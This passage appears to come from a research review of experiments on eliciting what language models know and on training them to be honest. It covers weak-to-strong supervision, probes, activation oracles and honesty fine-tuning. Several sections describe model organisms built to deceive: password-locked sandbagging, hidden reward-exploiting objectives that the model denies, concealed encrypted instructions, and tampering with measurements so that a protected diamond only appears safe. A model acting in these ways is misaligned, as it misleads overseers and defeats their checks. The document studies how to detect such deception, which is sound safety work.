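Christiano described an experiment of this kind in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). A language model has learned to predict English and French text but has seen few translations between them. Developers want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. Suppose they can check its answers about grammar against a textbook and those about definitions against a dictionary, but cannot check its answers about tone, such as whether a speaker sounds angry or sad. The model has some information about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next words. The developers train it to answer questions about grammar and definitions, then ask it about tone.

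In the situation that worries Christiano, nobody could score those last answers. In the experiment bilingual speakers can, and the experimenters simply keep their verdicts out of training. He set out the design as a grid:

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to make predictions | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives plausible answers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

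A tick means that training selected for that behaviour, and the question mark is what the experiment measures. Christiano's first version of the experiment had no middle row, and he guessed that it would fail. He thought the experiment was much more likely to work if developers also trained the model to give plausible answers about tone. A person who knows no French can still see that "*en colère* means 'angry'" doesn't answer whether the author is angry or sad, and can penalise it. Developers could also ask about the same construction in several contexts and penalise contradictions. A model that passes these checks gives either true answers about tone or made-up but convincing ones. Since it already gives true answers about grammar and definitions, giving true answers everywhere might be easiest for it to learn.

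One reader, who put the chance of a negative result above 80%, thought that training for plausibility would hide the problem. Models of any accuracy might pass the checks, so the answers could become much more plausible but only slightly more correct. Christiano replied that looking coherent however a person investigates takes a lot of work, and that each added check rules out more dishonest policies. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. The two agreed that a failure would count against relying on generalisation, but not against scalable oversight.

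He wanted only three to five categories because he expected the real problem to involve only a few large jumps, even though machine learning usually generalises better from thousands of categories. People answer some questions quickly and others after careful thought. They get some right only after an exhaustive analysis, and they never get others right. A model that has learned to be accurate on the first three kinds has to generalise to the fourth from very few examples of such a jump.

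Christiano's biggest concern about the design was that honest answers to questions about French resemble something in the model's original training data, while convincing fabrications don't. The model might therefore answer truthfully about tone because it has read people doing so, which wouldn't help it with facts that no human knows. He suggested moving to a domain such as the video game StarCraft, using a model that has learned to play the game but has never read about it. He also didn't expect a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, to adopt the instrumental policy. He thought a failure in models of that generation would probably have a more ordinary cause, and a success would leave the instrumental policy as his main reason for pessimism.

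### Scoring answers that training never saw

Later experiments follow the same basic plan. Researchers choose questions whose answers they have, withhold some of those answers from training, and use them to score the model. To test whether training produces an honest reporter, the model must already know the withheld answers, since otherwise a wrong answer shows only ignorance. The model must also be able to answer by predicting what the supervisor would say, and doing so must score well in training. Otherwise, a truthful result doesn't show that training favours honesty.

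Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they fine-tuned a much stronger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison they also fine-tuned the strong model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for what it could do. They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

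$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. In one of their experiments the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, which labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. The student was a classifier built on DINO, a newer vision model. It reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so

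$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{64.2-56.6}{74.9-56.6}=\frac{7.6}{18.3}\approx 0.42.$$

A second DINO model was less accurate, at 60.7%, but its PGR of 0.58 was higher than the first model's because its ceiling was only 63.7%.

This experiment partly answers the worry about training data. DINO had learned from images alone, without labels, so it couldn't have picked up the answers in training. Flawed labels drew out much of its latent knowledge. But nothing suggests that DINO had any special ability to predict AlexNet's mistakes.

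### Weak supervisors and strong students

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were 22 standard language benchmarks, chess puzzles, and reward modelling for ChatGPT. A reward model predicts which of several replies a person would prefer, and developers use its predictions to train a chatbot.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, though by very different amounts. On the language benchmarks, the PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. In chess it exceeded 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, and fell to nearly zero with the smallest supervisors. On reward modelling it was usually about 10% and almost never more than 20%. Reward modelling is the closest of the three tasks to how developers use human feedback.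 Burns and colleagues concluded that such feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

They could raise these figures with simple methods, none of which worked everywhere. The most successful on language tasks, an added "confidence loss", let the student trust its own judgement. In place of the supervisor's label $f_w(x)$, the training target becomes a mixture,

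$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x)+\alpha\,\hat f(x),$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is the student's own prediction, converted to a firm 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor is certain that a statement is false and the student leans towards true. With $\alpha=0.75$, the value used for the largest students, training pushes the student towards a 75% probability of "true" instead of 0%. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method helps when the student's first inclination is right. If its first inclination were to answer as a person would, the same method would reinforce that.

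For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without any preference labels, which added 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best moment brought the result to between 30% and 40%, but they found that moment using the correct labels, which a real overseer wouldn't have.

The largest students already had the knowledge needed to give most of the withheld answers on the language tasks. With five correct examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, they performed about as well on many benchmarks as models fine-tuned on correct labels. Five examples can't teach a model much science or ethics, so the knowledge must have been in the models already.

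It is much less clear that the students might realistically have learned to predict the supervisor instead. They did copy some mistakes, since they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. But larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones, even though training rewarded copying and they had more capacity to do it.

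Burns and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to human supervisors. Future models may represent human opinions and mistakes very well, whereas the students in these experiments had never learned to predict a smaller model's output. In Christiano's terms, the students lacked most of the machinery that would make the equivalent of a human simulator easy to learn. The results may therefore be better than developers should expect with human supervisors.

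### Why random mistakes are a weak test

Flipping some correct labels at random is a simpler way to imitate human error, but random errors are much easier to overcome than human ones. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, about 70 labels in any hundred similar questions are right, and the chance that wrong labels outnumber right ones is less than one in ten thousand. A student that fits one rule to all hundred questions will therefore learn the right one, and more labels make this more certain.

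If a supervisor instead misjudges every question of some kind, like the reviewers who keep mistaking a mannequin for a guard, all hundred labels are wrong. Overall accuracy may be 70% whether errors are random or systematic, but the true answer is also the best prediction of the label only when they are random.

Burns and colleagues tested this on science questions. They took one model's internal representation of each question, a long list of numbers, and trained supervisors on only the first part of the list. The student received the whole list, so it could reproduce any supervisor's answers exactly if it learned to ignore the numbers the supervisors lacked. The student was hardly more accurate than its supervisors. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the student was far more accurate than the labels.

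They also combined the two by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that saw 300 of the numbers. The student removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's own mistakes, so it finished about as accurate as the supervisor had been before they added the errors.

In a more extreme version, they made the supervisor trivial to imitate by adding to every question a sentence giving the supervisor's label for the answer, correct or incorrect. They then trained the student on those same labels. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and with the confidence loss it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. The student started with the same knowledge as before, but it could now score perfectly in training by copying the label from the question.

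Of the 2023 experiments, this one comes closest to meeting both conditions, and its result is what Christiano's argument predicts. Its weakness is that the question states the overseer's verdict, whereas in real training a model has to infer what a person would say. The students that had to infer their supervisors' errors copied only some of them. Which case resembles real training depends on how hard it is to infer a person's verdict.

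Theoretical results suggest a similar conclusion. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on a student's error and traces the main limitations to the quality of the supervisor and to a training objective that rewards the student for matching the supervisor's labels. It also proves, for one class of problems and under certain assumptions, that the student outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree. This guarantees no improvement for a student that copies its supervisor perfectly, so the paper advises against training for too long on weak labels.

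### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers can avoid a supervisor's mistakes by training only on questions that the supervisor gets right. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested how well this works in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), using science questions, general-knowledge trivia and school mathematics. They sorted questions by seven measures of difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. In one comparison, they trained a model on high-school science and tested it on college science. In another, they trained on mathematics problems with two or three steps and tested on problems with six to eleven.

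Their measure resembles PGR but starts from a different baseline, the strong model's own performance with no training examples:

$$\mathrm{SGR}=\frac{\text{trained on easy}-\text{untrained}}{\text{trained on hard}-\text{untrained}},$$

where SGR stands for supervision gap recovered and every score is for hard questions. The choice of baseline can change the picture. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong model scores 75% before any training and 78% after it, and the ceiling is 80%. The PGR is $18/20$, or 90%, while the gain over the untrained model is $3/5$, or 60%, of what was available. In the chess experiments by Burns and colleagues, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning. Training had made those students worse at the task, and PGR doesn't register that.

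Even on the stricter measure, Hase and colleagues usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. The result held for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters and for several training methods, though it may weaken when the hard questions are much harder than the easy ones. Easy data could even work better than hard data when hard questions cost more to label or had more labelling errors. Labelling errors can quickly become more common in specialised subjects, and Hase and colleagues cite a finding that physicists who have doctorates or are studying for them can get as many as 40% of some objective physics questions wrong.

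These models plainly contained the information needed for many of the withheld answers. Some were given only eight or ten examples in a prompt, which could show what kind of answer the researchers wanted but could hardly teach college science. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out information already in a model, however hard the question is.

The experiments are weaker evidence about honesty, because they didn't distinguish an honest reporter from a good simulator of people. A model that imitated a high-school student would have failed the college questions, so the results count against that kind of simulator. But a model that imitated whoever writes the answer key would have passed, because the same sort of expert can answer both sets, whereas no expert knows the answers to Christiano's hardest questions.

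Results in chess were less encouraging. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on puzzles that people find easy and tested them on puzzles with a difficulty rating of 2000 or more. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on the hard puzzles they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. The original training data contained the moves that strong amateurs and better players made in their games, whereas a puzzle asks for the best move. On easy puzzles these are often the same, so training on them may not have taught the models whether to give the best move or the one a good player would make. The models may also not have known the answers to the hard puzzles. Even strong results after training on hard puzzles wouldn't show what a model knew beforehand, because it can learn a good deal of new chess from 50,000 puzzles.

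### Labels chosen for coherence

More recent work drops the supervisor's labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label a set of questions itself and then trained it on those labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for labels that fit together, on the assumption that the model already has the concept the researchers want.

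Let $D$ be a set of examples $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$. The method gives the set a score

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)-I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the pretrained model $\theta$ predicts each label from all the others. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the penalty for contradictions, a model could score well by giving every example the same label.

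A small example uses two pairs of opposite claims. One pair is about whether honesty or lying is more harmless, and the other is about whether writing correct code or cheating on a software test is more harmless. One claim in each pair must be true, but logic alone doesn't determine which. The model's concept of harmlessness connects the pairs, so once "honesty is more harmless than lying" is labelled true, the model predicts that the claim in favour of correct code is true as well.

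Trying every possible labelling of thousands of examples is infeasible, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels and proceeds one example at a time. It gives the example the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score goes up. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, more often early in the search, to recover from a bad start. Even when the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

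Training on these labels gave 77.0% accuracy on mathematical solutions, compared with 78.1% for correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. For judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, training on these labels gave 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for human annotators' labels. Before training, the models were close to chance on all three tasks.

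Wen and colleagues also chose a task on which models are much better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the man's. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time. The model reached 79.7% accuracy after training on its own labels and 80.5% after training on correct ones. The researchers could score the answers because the bloggers had reported their own gender. Unlike the school questions and the common benchmarks, this task required answers that the model's overseers couldn't have supplied or judged well.

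The training used no human labels, so it didn't directly reward the model for predicting a supervisor. But popular opinion is also coherent, so a search for coherence could find it instead of the truth. TruthfulQA tests for this by asking about things that many people get wrong, and the method mostly found the truth. This is good evidence that the method can avoid popular opinion on questions that many people get wrong. It may have succeeded partly because the model could have read the many articles that correct common misconceptions, and no such articles exist for mistakes that everyone still makes.

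In one control, Wen and colleagues found that the model did substantially better with its own labels than with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that random errors are easier to overcome than systematic ones. Both results make sense if, as they suspect, a model's mistakes follow from its own concept of a correct answer. Its labels would then clearly indicate a concept it already has, while random errors would obscure that concept. When a supervisor's systematic mistakes follow from a different concept, the supervisor's labels may indicate the wrong concept just as clearly.

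The method can find only concepts that the model represents strongly. To show this, the researchers supposed that someone prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. Its answers matched that preference no better than chance, because mentioning the sun plays no part in how the model judges poems. The method may also miss less arbitrary concepts that a developer cares about, if the model represents them only weakly.

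They then used a version of the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The researchers suspected that human labels are better for mathematics and code, where answers are more clear-cut. A production-quality reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants. The comparison therefore measures how highly another trained model rated them, and that model might also miss errors that people can't detect.

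Later work suggests that ICM's elaborate search may be unnecessary. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared ICM with simpler methods to find out which of its features matter. One of the simpler methods, bootstrapping, puts a model's own answers into its prompt as examples, has it answer again, and repeats. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that bootstrapping produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute.

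### When a false concept is more coherent

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM, bootstrapping and debate as ways of making a model's answers jointly more probable. More probable answers have a shorter description for anyone who already has the model, so searching for coherence amounts to applying a simplicity prior that starts from a pretrained model. This is the kind of prior that matters for Christiano's argument. The prior favours the truth if the truth is the simplest pattern in the model's own terms.

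An invented example shows how decisive a small difference could be. Suppose that when labels follow the truth, the model predicts each one with a probability of 0.90 from the rest. When they follow some other concept, such as what a typical reader would believe, it predicts each with a probability of 0.95. The other concept saves

$$\log_2\frac{0.95}{0.90}\approx 0.078\ \text{bits}$$

per label, or 78 bits over a thousand labels. A search that maximises coherence would choose the false labelling, and collecting more examples would only widen the gap.

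Canavan and colleagues built datasets in which another concept competes with the truth. They tested methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy questions. They applied these methods through prompts and through probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and used prompts for bootstrapping. They didn't test ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes the whole model, so ICM's successes might hold up better than these results suggest.

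In one test, the model had to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from incorrect ones. The researchers added to each prompt a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than two. The researchers attribute the difference to opinions standing out more to a language model than punctuation or tense.

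Many of these answers were demonstrably available in the model, because the same methods had found them when no character was present. The methods could also pick up the character's stated opinion instead of the truth, even though no training signal rewarded agreement with it. When Burns and colleagues did reward agreement, the student lost almost all of its advantage over its supervisor. The opinion in the mathematics test caused only a partial loss of accuracy, but it affected methods meant for use when no one can check the answers.

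A second dataset contained political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. Every method mostly tracked political leaning when the prompt asked about it, but nearly all of them still tracked it more closely than truth when the prompt asked which statements were true. This result is harder to interpret as a failure to report what the model knows, because the model, Llama 3.1 8B, may have lacked the facts needed to check a politician's claim. But the pattern recurred with online comments, where most methods tended to detect toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexually explicit content.

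Two possible remedies helped in part, but neither worked reliably across the datasets. One combined many probes, in the hope that some would find the right concept, and the other used easy labelled questions to rule out wrong ones.

### Rare failures and unanswerable questions

Most earlier tests used datasets with roughly equal numbers of true and false answers, and some methods depend on this balance. For example, the confidence loss on the language tasks treats half of each batch as true. Real overseers often look for something rare, such as one malicious program among thousands of harmless ones. Canavan and colleagues tested the methods on such rare cases using sequences of computer commands. They scored each method by how often it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where 50% is chance.

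When 99% or all of the unlabelled training sequences were safe, most methods ranked no more than 75% of pairs correctly. The exception was a probe trained only on simple statements comparing the sizes of numbers, which ranked 87% correctly with Llama 3.1 70B but 67% with the 8B model. Its training included none of the command sequences, so their imbalance couldn't affect it. It is encouraging for easy-to-hard training that a probe trained on such a different task transferred to malicious code at all, but the smaller model's result shows that such transfer isn't guaranteed.

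An overseer also needs to know when a model has no answer. The researchers mixed the mathematics problems with statements about what society ought to do, which have no agreed truth value. A good method would give strong verdicts on the mathematics and stay near the middle on the political statements. They measured the share of the total spread in scores that came from the mathematics problems, where 50% would mean equally strong verdicts on both. No method reached 60%, though some judged the mathematics well. The researchers could tell which verdicts had no basis because they wrote the dataset, but an overseer who can't check the answers would see similarly strong verdicts on questions the model can answer and on ones it can't.

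## Experiments on models with known hidden knowledge

A model that answers wrongly may still know the right answer, and the experiments on transfer couldn't always show whether it did. Researchers can reduce this doubt by planting the knowledge themselves. They train a model to use a fact without stating it, confirm that the fact affects its behaviour, and score methods for recovering the fact against the planted answer. They have to choose facts that people already know because, as Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, there would be no correct answers to score against if the questions were ones human experts can't answer.

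Some of the methods read a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. Others try to get the model to state the fact.

### Finding truth without labels

The simplest way to read activations is a linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. For a statement $x$ with activations $\phi(x)$, the probe computes

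$$p(x)=\sigma\big(\theta^{T}\phi(x)+b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Developers usually choose the weights $\theta$ and the offset $b$ to fit statements that people have labelled true or false. The model itself doesn't change.

Labels are the scarce ingredient when nobody can check the answers, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. They turned each question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). To stop the probe from simply detecting the final word, they subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for "No". They then searched for a probe that minimised, averaged over all pairs,

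$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could minimize this term by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of $0.01+0.04=0.05$, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

This method, contrast-consistent search, averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models. Asking the same models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. The loss doesn't identify which of the two groups of answers is true, so the researchers used the accuracy of whichever assignment scored higher.

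Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting each prompt with a series of incorrect answers. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on it rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. They noted that a series of correct answers had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. The result therefore does not establish that the model still represented the truth while imitating falsehoods. They did not test models that had learned to lie.

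A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss has no special connection with truth. Take any yes-or-no feature $h$ of a question, such as whether it mentions a city. A probe that outputs $h$ for the "Yes" text and $1-h$ for the "No" text has a loss of

$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2+\min\{h,1-h\}^2=0,$$

which is the best possible score. The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so the outcome depends on which feature the search tends to find.

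Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of them perfectly separated the prompts by the added word instead. When the prompt gave a character's opinion of the review, the probes detected that opinion. The model had not lost the information about the reviews, since plots of its activations still showed some separation between positive and negative ones, but another feature was more prominent.

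The test with the character's opinion resembles the later mathematics test by Canavan and colleagues. It is the more worrying of the two for Christiano's problem because an overseer is one character a model can simulate, and Farquhar and colleagues expect that more sophisticated searches will also have trouble separating what a model knows from what a simulated character believes.

### Models that answer wrongly on cue

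Mallen and colleagues built the kind of test that the 2022 work lacked. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, the mistake is to accept sums whose first digit is one too high, so the model should answer "true" to 23 + 45 = 78 for Bob and "false" for Alice. They produced 96 of these "quirky" models from 12 datasets and eight base models.

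They then recreated Christiano's problem on a small scale by training probes on Alice's questions alone. On those questions, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either one. The two differ only on Bob's questions.

In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the truth, even when the model gave Bob's answer. In later layers, they sometimes tracked the model's output instead. A developer who couldn't check Bob's answers would still have to choose a layer, so Mallen and colleagues proposed a rule that uses only trusted examples. The rule picks the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on Alice's questions as at the best layer.

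In the hardest test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method, a labelled probe on contrast pairs, averaged 0.79. Probes that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. By the measure used in the weak-to-strong experiments, the best method recovered 75% of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% of the gap when the questions were no harder than those in its training set.

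The methods that need no labels did worse. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap on the hardest test when trained only on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the data, even though its ability to use unlabelled data was supposed to be its advantage. The drop fits Farquhar and colleagues' finding, because a dataset that mixes Alice and Bob contains more features that the method could find instead of the truth.

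Another method learned the typical pattern of probe outputs on Alice's easy questions, then only flagged departures from it. Using the best probes, it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It did worst on the datasets where the model's answers for the two characters differed least, which suggests that it mostly detected the change in behaviour rather than Bob's name.

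These results are among the best evidence that a model can represent a fact accurately while outputting something else. But the models were trained to give true answers for Alice, which favored keeping the accurate representation, and a name in the prompt marked every case in which to depart from those answers. A model trained only on one overseer's flawed labels gets no such marker. The amount of retraining may matter too. Most of the models learned their quirks through a small set of added weights, and recovery with the best method was somewhat lower (69% instead of 76%) when the researchers retrained all the weights.

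### Tampered measurements

In the original vault problem, the danger is that an AI system will make the evidence look good without protecting the diamond. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a programming exercise. A short Python program creates a vault with a diamond in it, and a "protector" and a "robber" then each run several commands. The program then measures the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". A robber can defeat all three measurements by taking the diamond, leaving an equally hard rock, and rewriting the code that reports the shine and the description.

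The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements. They gave detection methods a trusted set of simple programs, whose measurements are always right, and an untrusted set in which some positive measurements are fake, with no labels marking the fakes. The methods had to score programs that really kept the diamond above those that only appeared to.

One method used failed tampering. If a program fakes the shine and the description but not the hardness, the measurements disagree, which shows that something is wrong. The researchers trained a probe to recognise the activations that accompany such disagreements, then applied it to programs where all three measurements agreed. Another method removed from the activations the direction that best separated positive from negative measurements. The researchers hoped that a probe trained on the trusted set would then have to use information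 about the diamond itself.

Four methods clearly beat simple baselines on the diamond programs. Roger and colleagues say in one place that these methods fell well short of a model trained on the true answers, and in another that they nearly matched it. In a second dataset, an AI in a story plans either to earn a sum of money or to deceive its auditors about it. The probe for failed tampering did best there but was still far from perfect, and some baselines tended to rank the deceptive plans above the honest ones.

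No method made much progress on the most realistic dataset, where the task is to tell whether a program is correct or only passes its tests. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The model was poor at predicting the test results, so it may not have known which programs were wrong. The dataset also had no equivalent of failed tampering. The most successful approach learns from such failures, which is a general limitation because a system that tampers only when it will succeed provides none.

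### Describing activations in words

A probe answers one question, which its developers must choose in advance. An activation oracle, the kind of model that earlier named a secret word, can take any question in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* built one by inserting activations from a target model into a copy of the same model, in place of words in the copy's prompt, and training the copy on about a million examples. These included questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and tasks that involved predicting the text just before or after the activations.

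None of this training used models with hidden knowledge. The test models included 20 that had each learned to hint at a word without saying it, and others that followed coded instructions without revealing them. When asked directly, the oracle named the word in only 21% of cases, though this beat the 4% achieved by the best earlier method for reading activations. On the coded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. Methods that used only the target's text were also competitive, since the oracle matched or beat the best of them on only two of three tasks. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, had also found both text-only and activation-based methods effective on a model with a secret word.

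An oracle can also give a right answer without reading anything hidden. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can reconstruct the text that produced an activation and answer from that text. Secret words avoid this problem because they don't appear in the prompt. The paper's proposed changes include better conversational training data and using activations from several layers at once.

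Vague answers are another difficulty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites tests of publicly released oracles on safety tasks, in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also finds that an oracle's stated confidence does not reflect the uncertainty visible in its activations. Oracles may also favour whichever option comes last in a question, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) presents the options in both orders when it asks them whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in deployment.

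### Descriptions scored by reconstruction

Oracles learn from questions with known answers. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, need no answers at all. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains, they consist of two language models. A verbaliser $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a written description, and a reconstructor $R$ tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Developers train both to minimise the squared distance

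$$\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2.$$

Because nobody chooses the questions, a description could include concepts that researchers hadn't thought to ask about. This would be valuable for inaccessible information, where people may not know what to ask.

The design closely resembles the contest proposal that rewarded a reporter for being useful to a second AI, and it has the same gap. Training rewards descriptions that inform the reconstructor, whether or not they are true as a human would read them.

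*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a surrogate model to test whether the true account of an activation would score higher than false or mismatched ones. The true account won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations, but only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent versions of itself that contained one, two or four false claims. Changing the same number of words without changing any claim left the result at chance, so the scoring does detect falsehood, but only weakly. These results suggest that a description can pick out one activation from hundreds and still be wrong on the point that an overseer cares about. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same point in its title.

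Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that with more training under the standard method, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also included more unsupported details. They propose scoring a description by the whole range of activations compatible with it, instead of by a single reconstruction.

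Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions reveal latent knowledge, show that a hint misled a model, or show that a model made up an answer. Performance improved on every test early in training but later got worse on some. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, an overseer without known answers would have trouble deciding when to stop training. Bazzani and Mossing improved the results by using several layers and positions and by reducing false claims.

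### Teaching dishonest models to be honest

Developers can also change the model so that it states what it knows. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compares many ways of doing this, using five settings. The study, done at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive.

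| Setting | How the model misleads | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Picks wrong answers when a user implies a harmful purpose | Picks right answers to the same questions asked neutrally |
| Password lock | Solves mathematics problems only as well as a weaker model | Solves them when the prompt contains a password |
| Secret constraint | Follows an encrypted instruction and denies knowing of one | Its answers obey the instruction |
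| Hidden objective | Exploits flaws in the way developers score answers and denies it | Sometimes describes the objective in other contexts |
| Role pressure | Misstates a fact to suit an assigned role | States it correctly outside the role |

The researchers trained models to mislead in the password, constraint and objective settings. In the other two they used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released.

They did not let any method use labels or examples from these settings. A method could learn from unrelated material, but not, for instance, from anything that required knowing the encryption. The study therefore tests transfer from checkable to uncheckable questions, and the models also had reasons to answer falsely.

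The best single method was generic honesty fine-tuning. The researchers wrote thousands of instructions that push a model to deceive, such as telling a car-repair assistant to play down safety problems. They then trained the test models on honest replies to questions about whether they had deceptive instructions or had just misled someone. This raised the average honesty rate across the five settings from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that ask for honesty raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated code or web text had much less effect, so the models weren't merely forgetting how to lie. The training data included none of the withheld facts, so it couldn't have taught them to the models.

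With the best combination, honesty was near or above 80% under harm pressure, under role pressure and with the secret constraint. The secret constraint is the most relevant to Christiano's argument. A model that answered by predicting an overseer who couldn't read the code would keep denying the instruction or invent one. The trained model often decoded the instruction and reported it. A model that predicted the researchers, who could read the code, would also have reported it, but nothing in the honesty training involved the code.

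The hidden objective was much harder. Honesty fine-tuning reached 36%, and prompting reached 10%. This is also the setting where it is least clear that the model knows the answers, because the questions concern its own goals, and Wang and colleagues weren't sure what score was attainable.

Wang and colleagues also tried to detect lies. Showing a model one of its own transcripts and asking whether it contained falsehoods gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Using the honesty-trained version of the model as the judge raised this to 0.88. Models that had learned to lie about something often identified the lie when it was quoted in a separate context. The researchers take this as some evidence that consistent deception doesn't easily arise by default, though they made little effort to build models that would keep up a lie in every context.

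Methods that used activations did badly. Adding a direction meant to represent honesty gave an AUROC of 0.54 for lie detection, and truth probes did poorly enough in two settings that the researchers dropped them. By contrast, probes did well on quirky models. One difference is that those probes were trained on the same kind of question they were tested on, while these had to transfer from generic true and false statements. In the harm pressure setting, the researchers did find an internal feature in a smaller Claude model that tracked the correct multiple-choice answer perfectly, but reading the knowledge there required a method fitted to that one setting.

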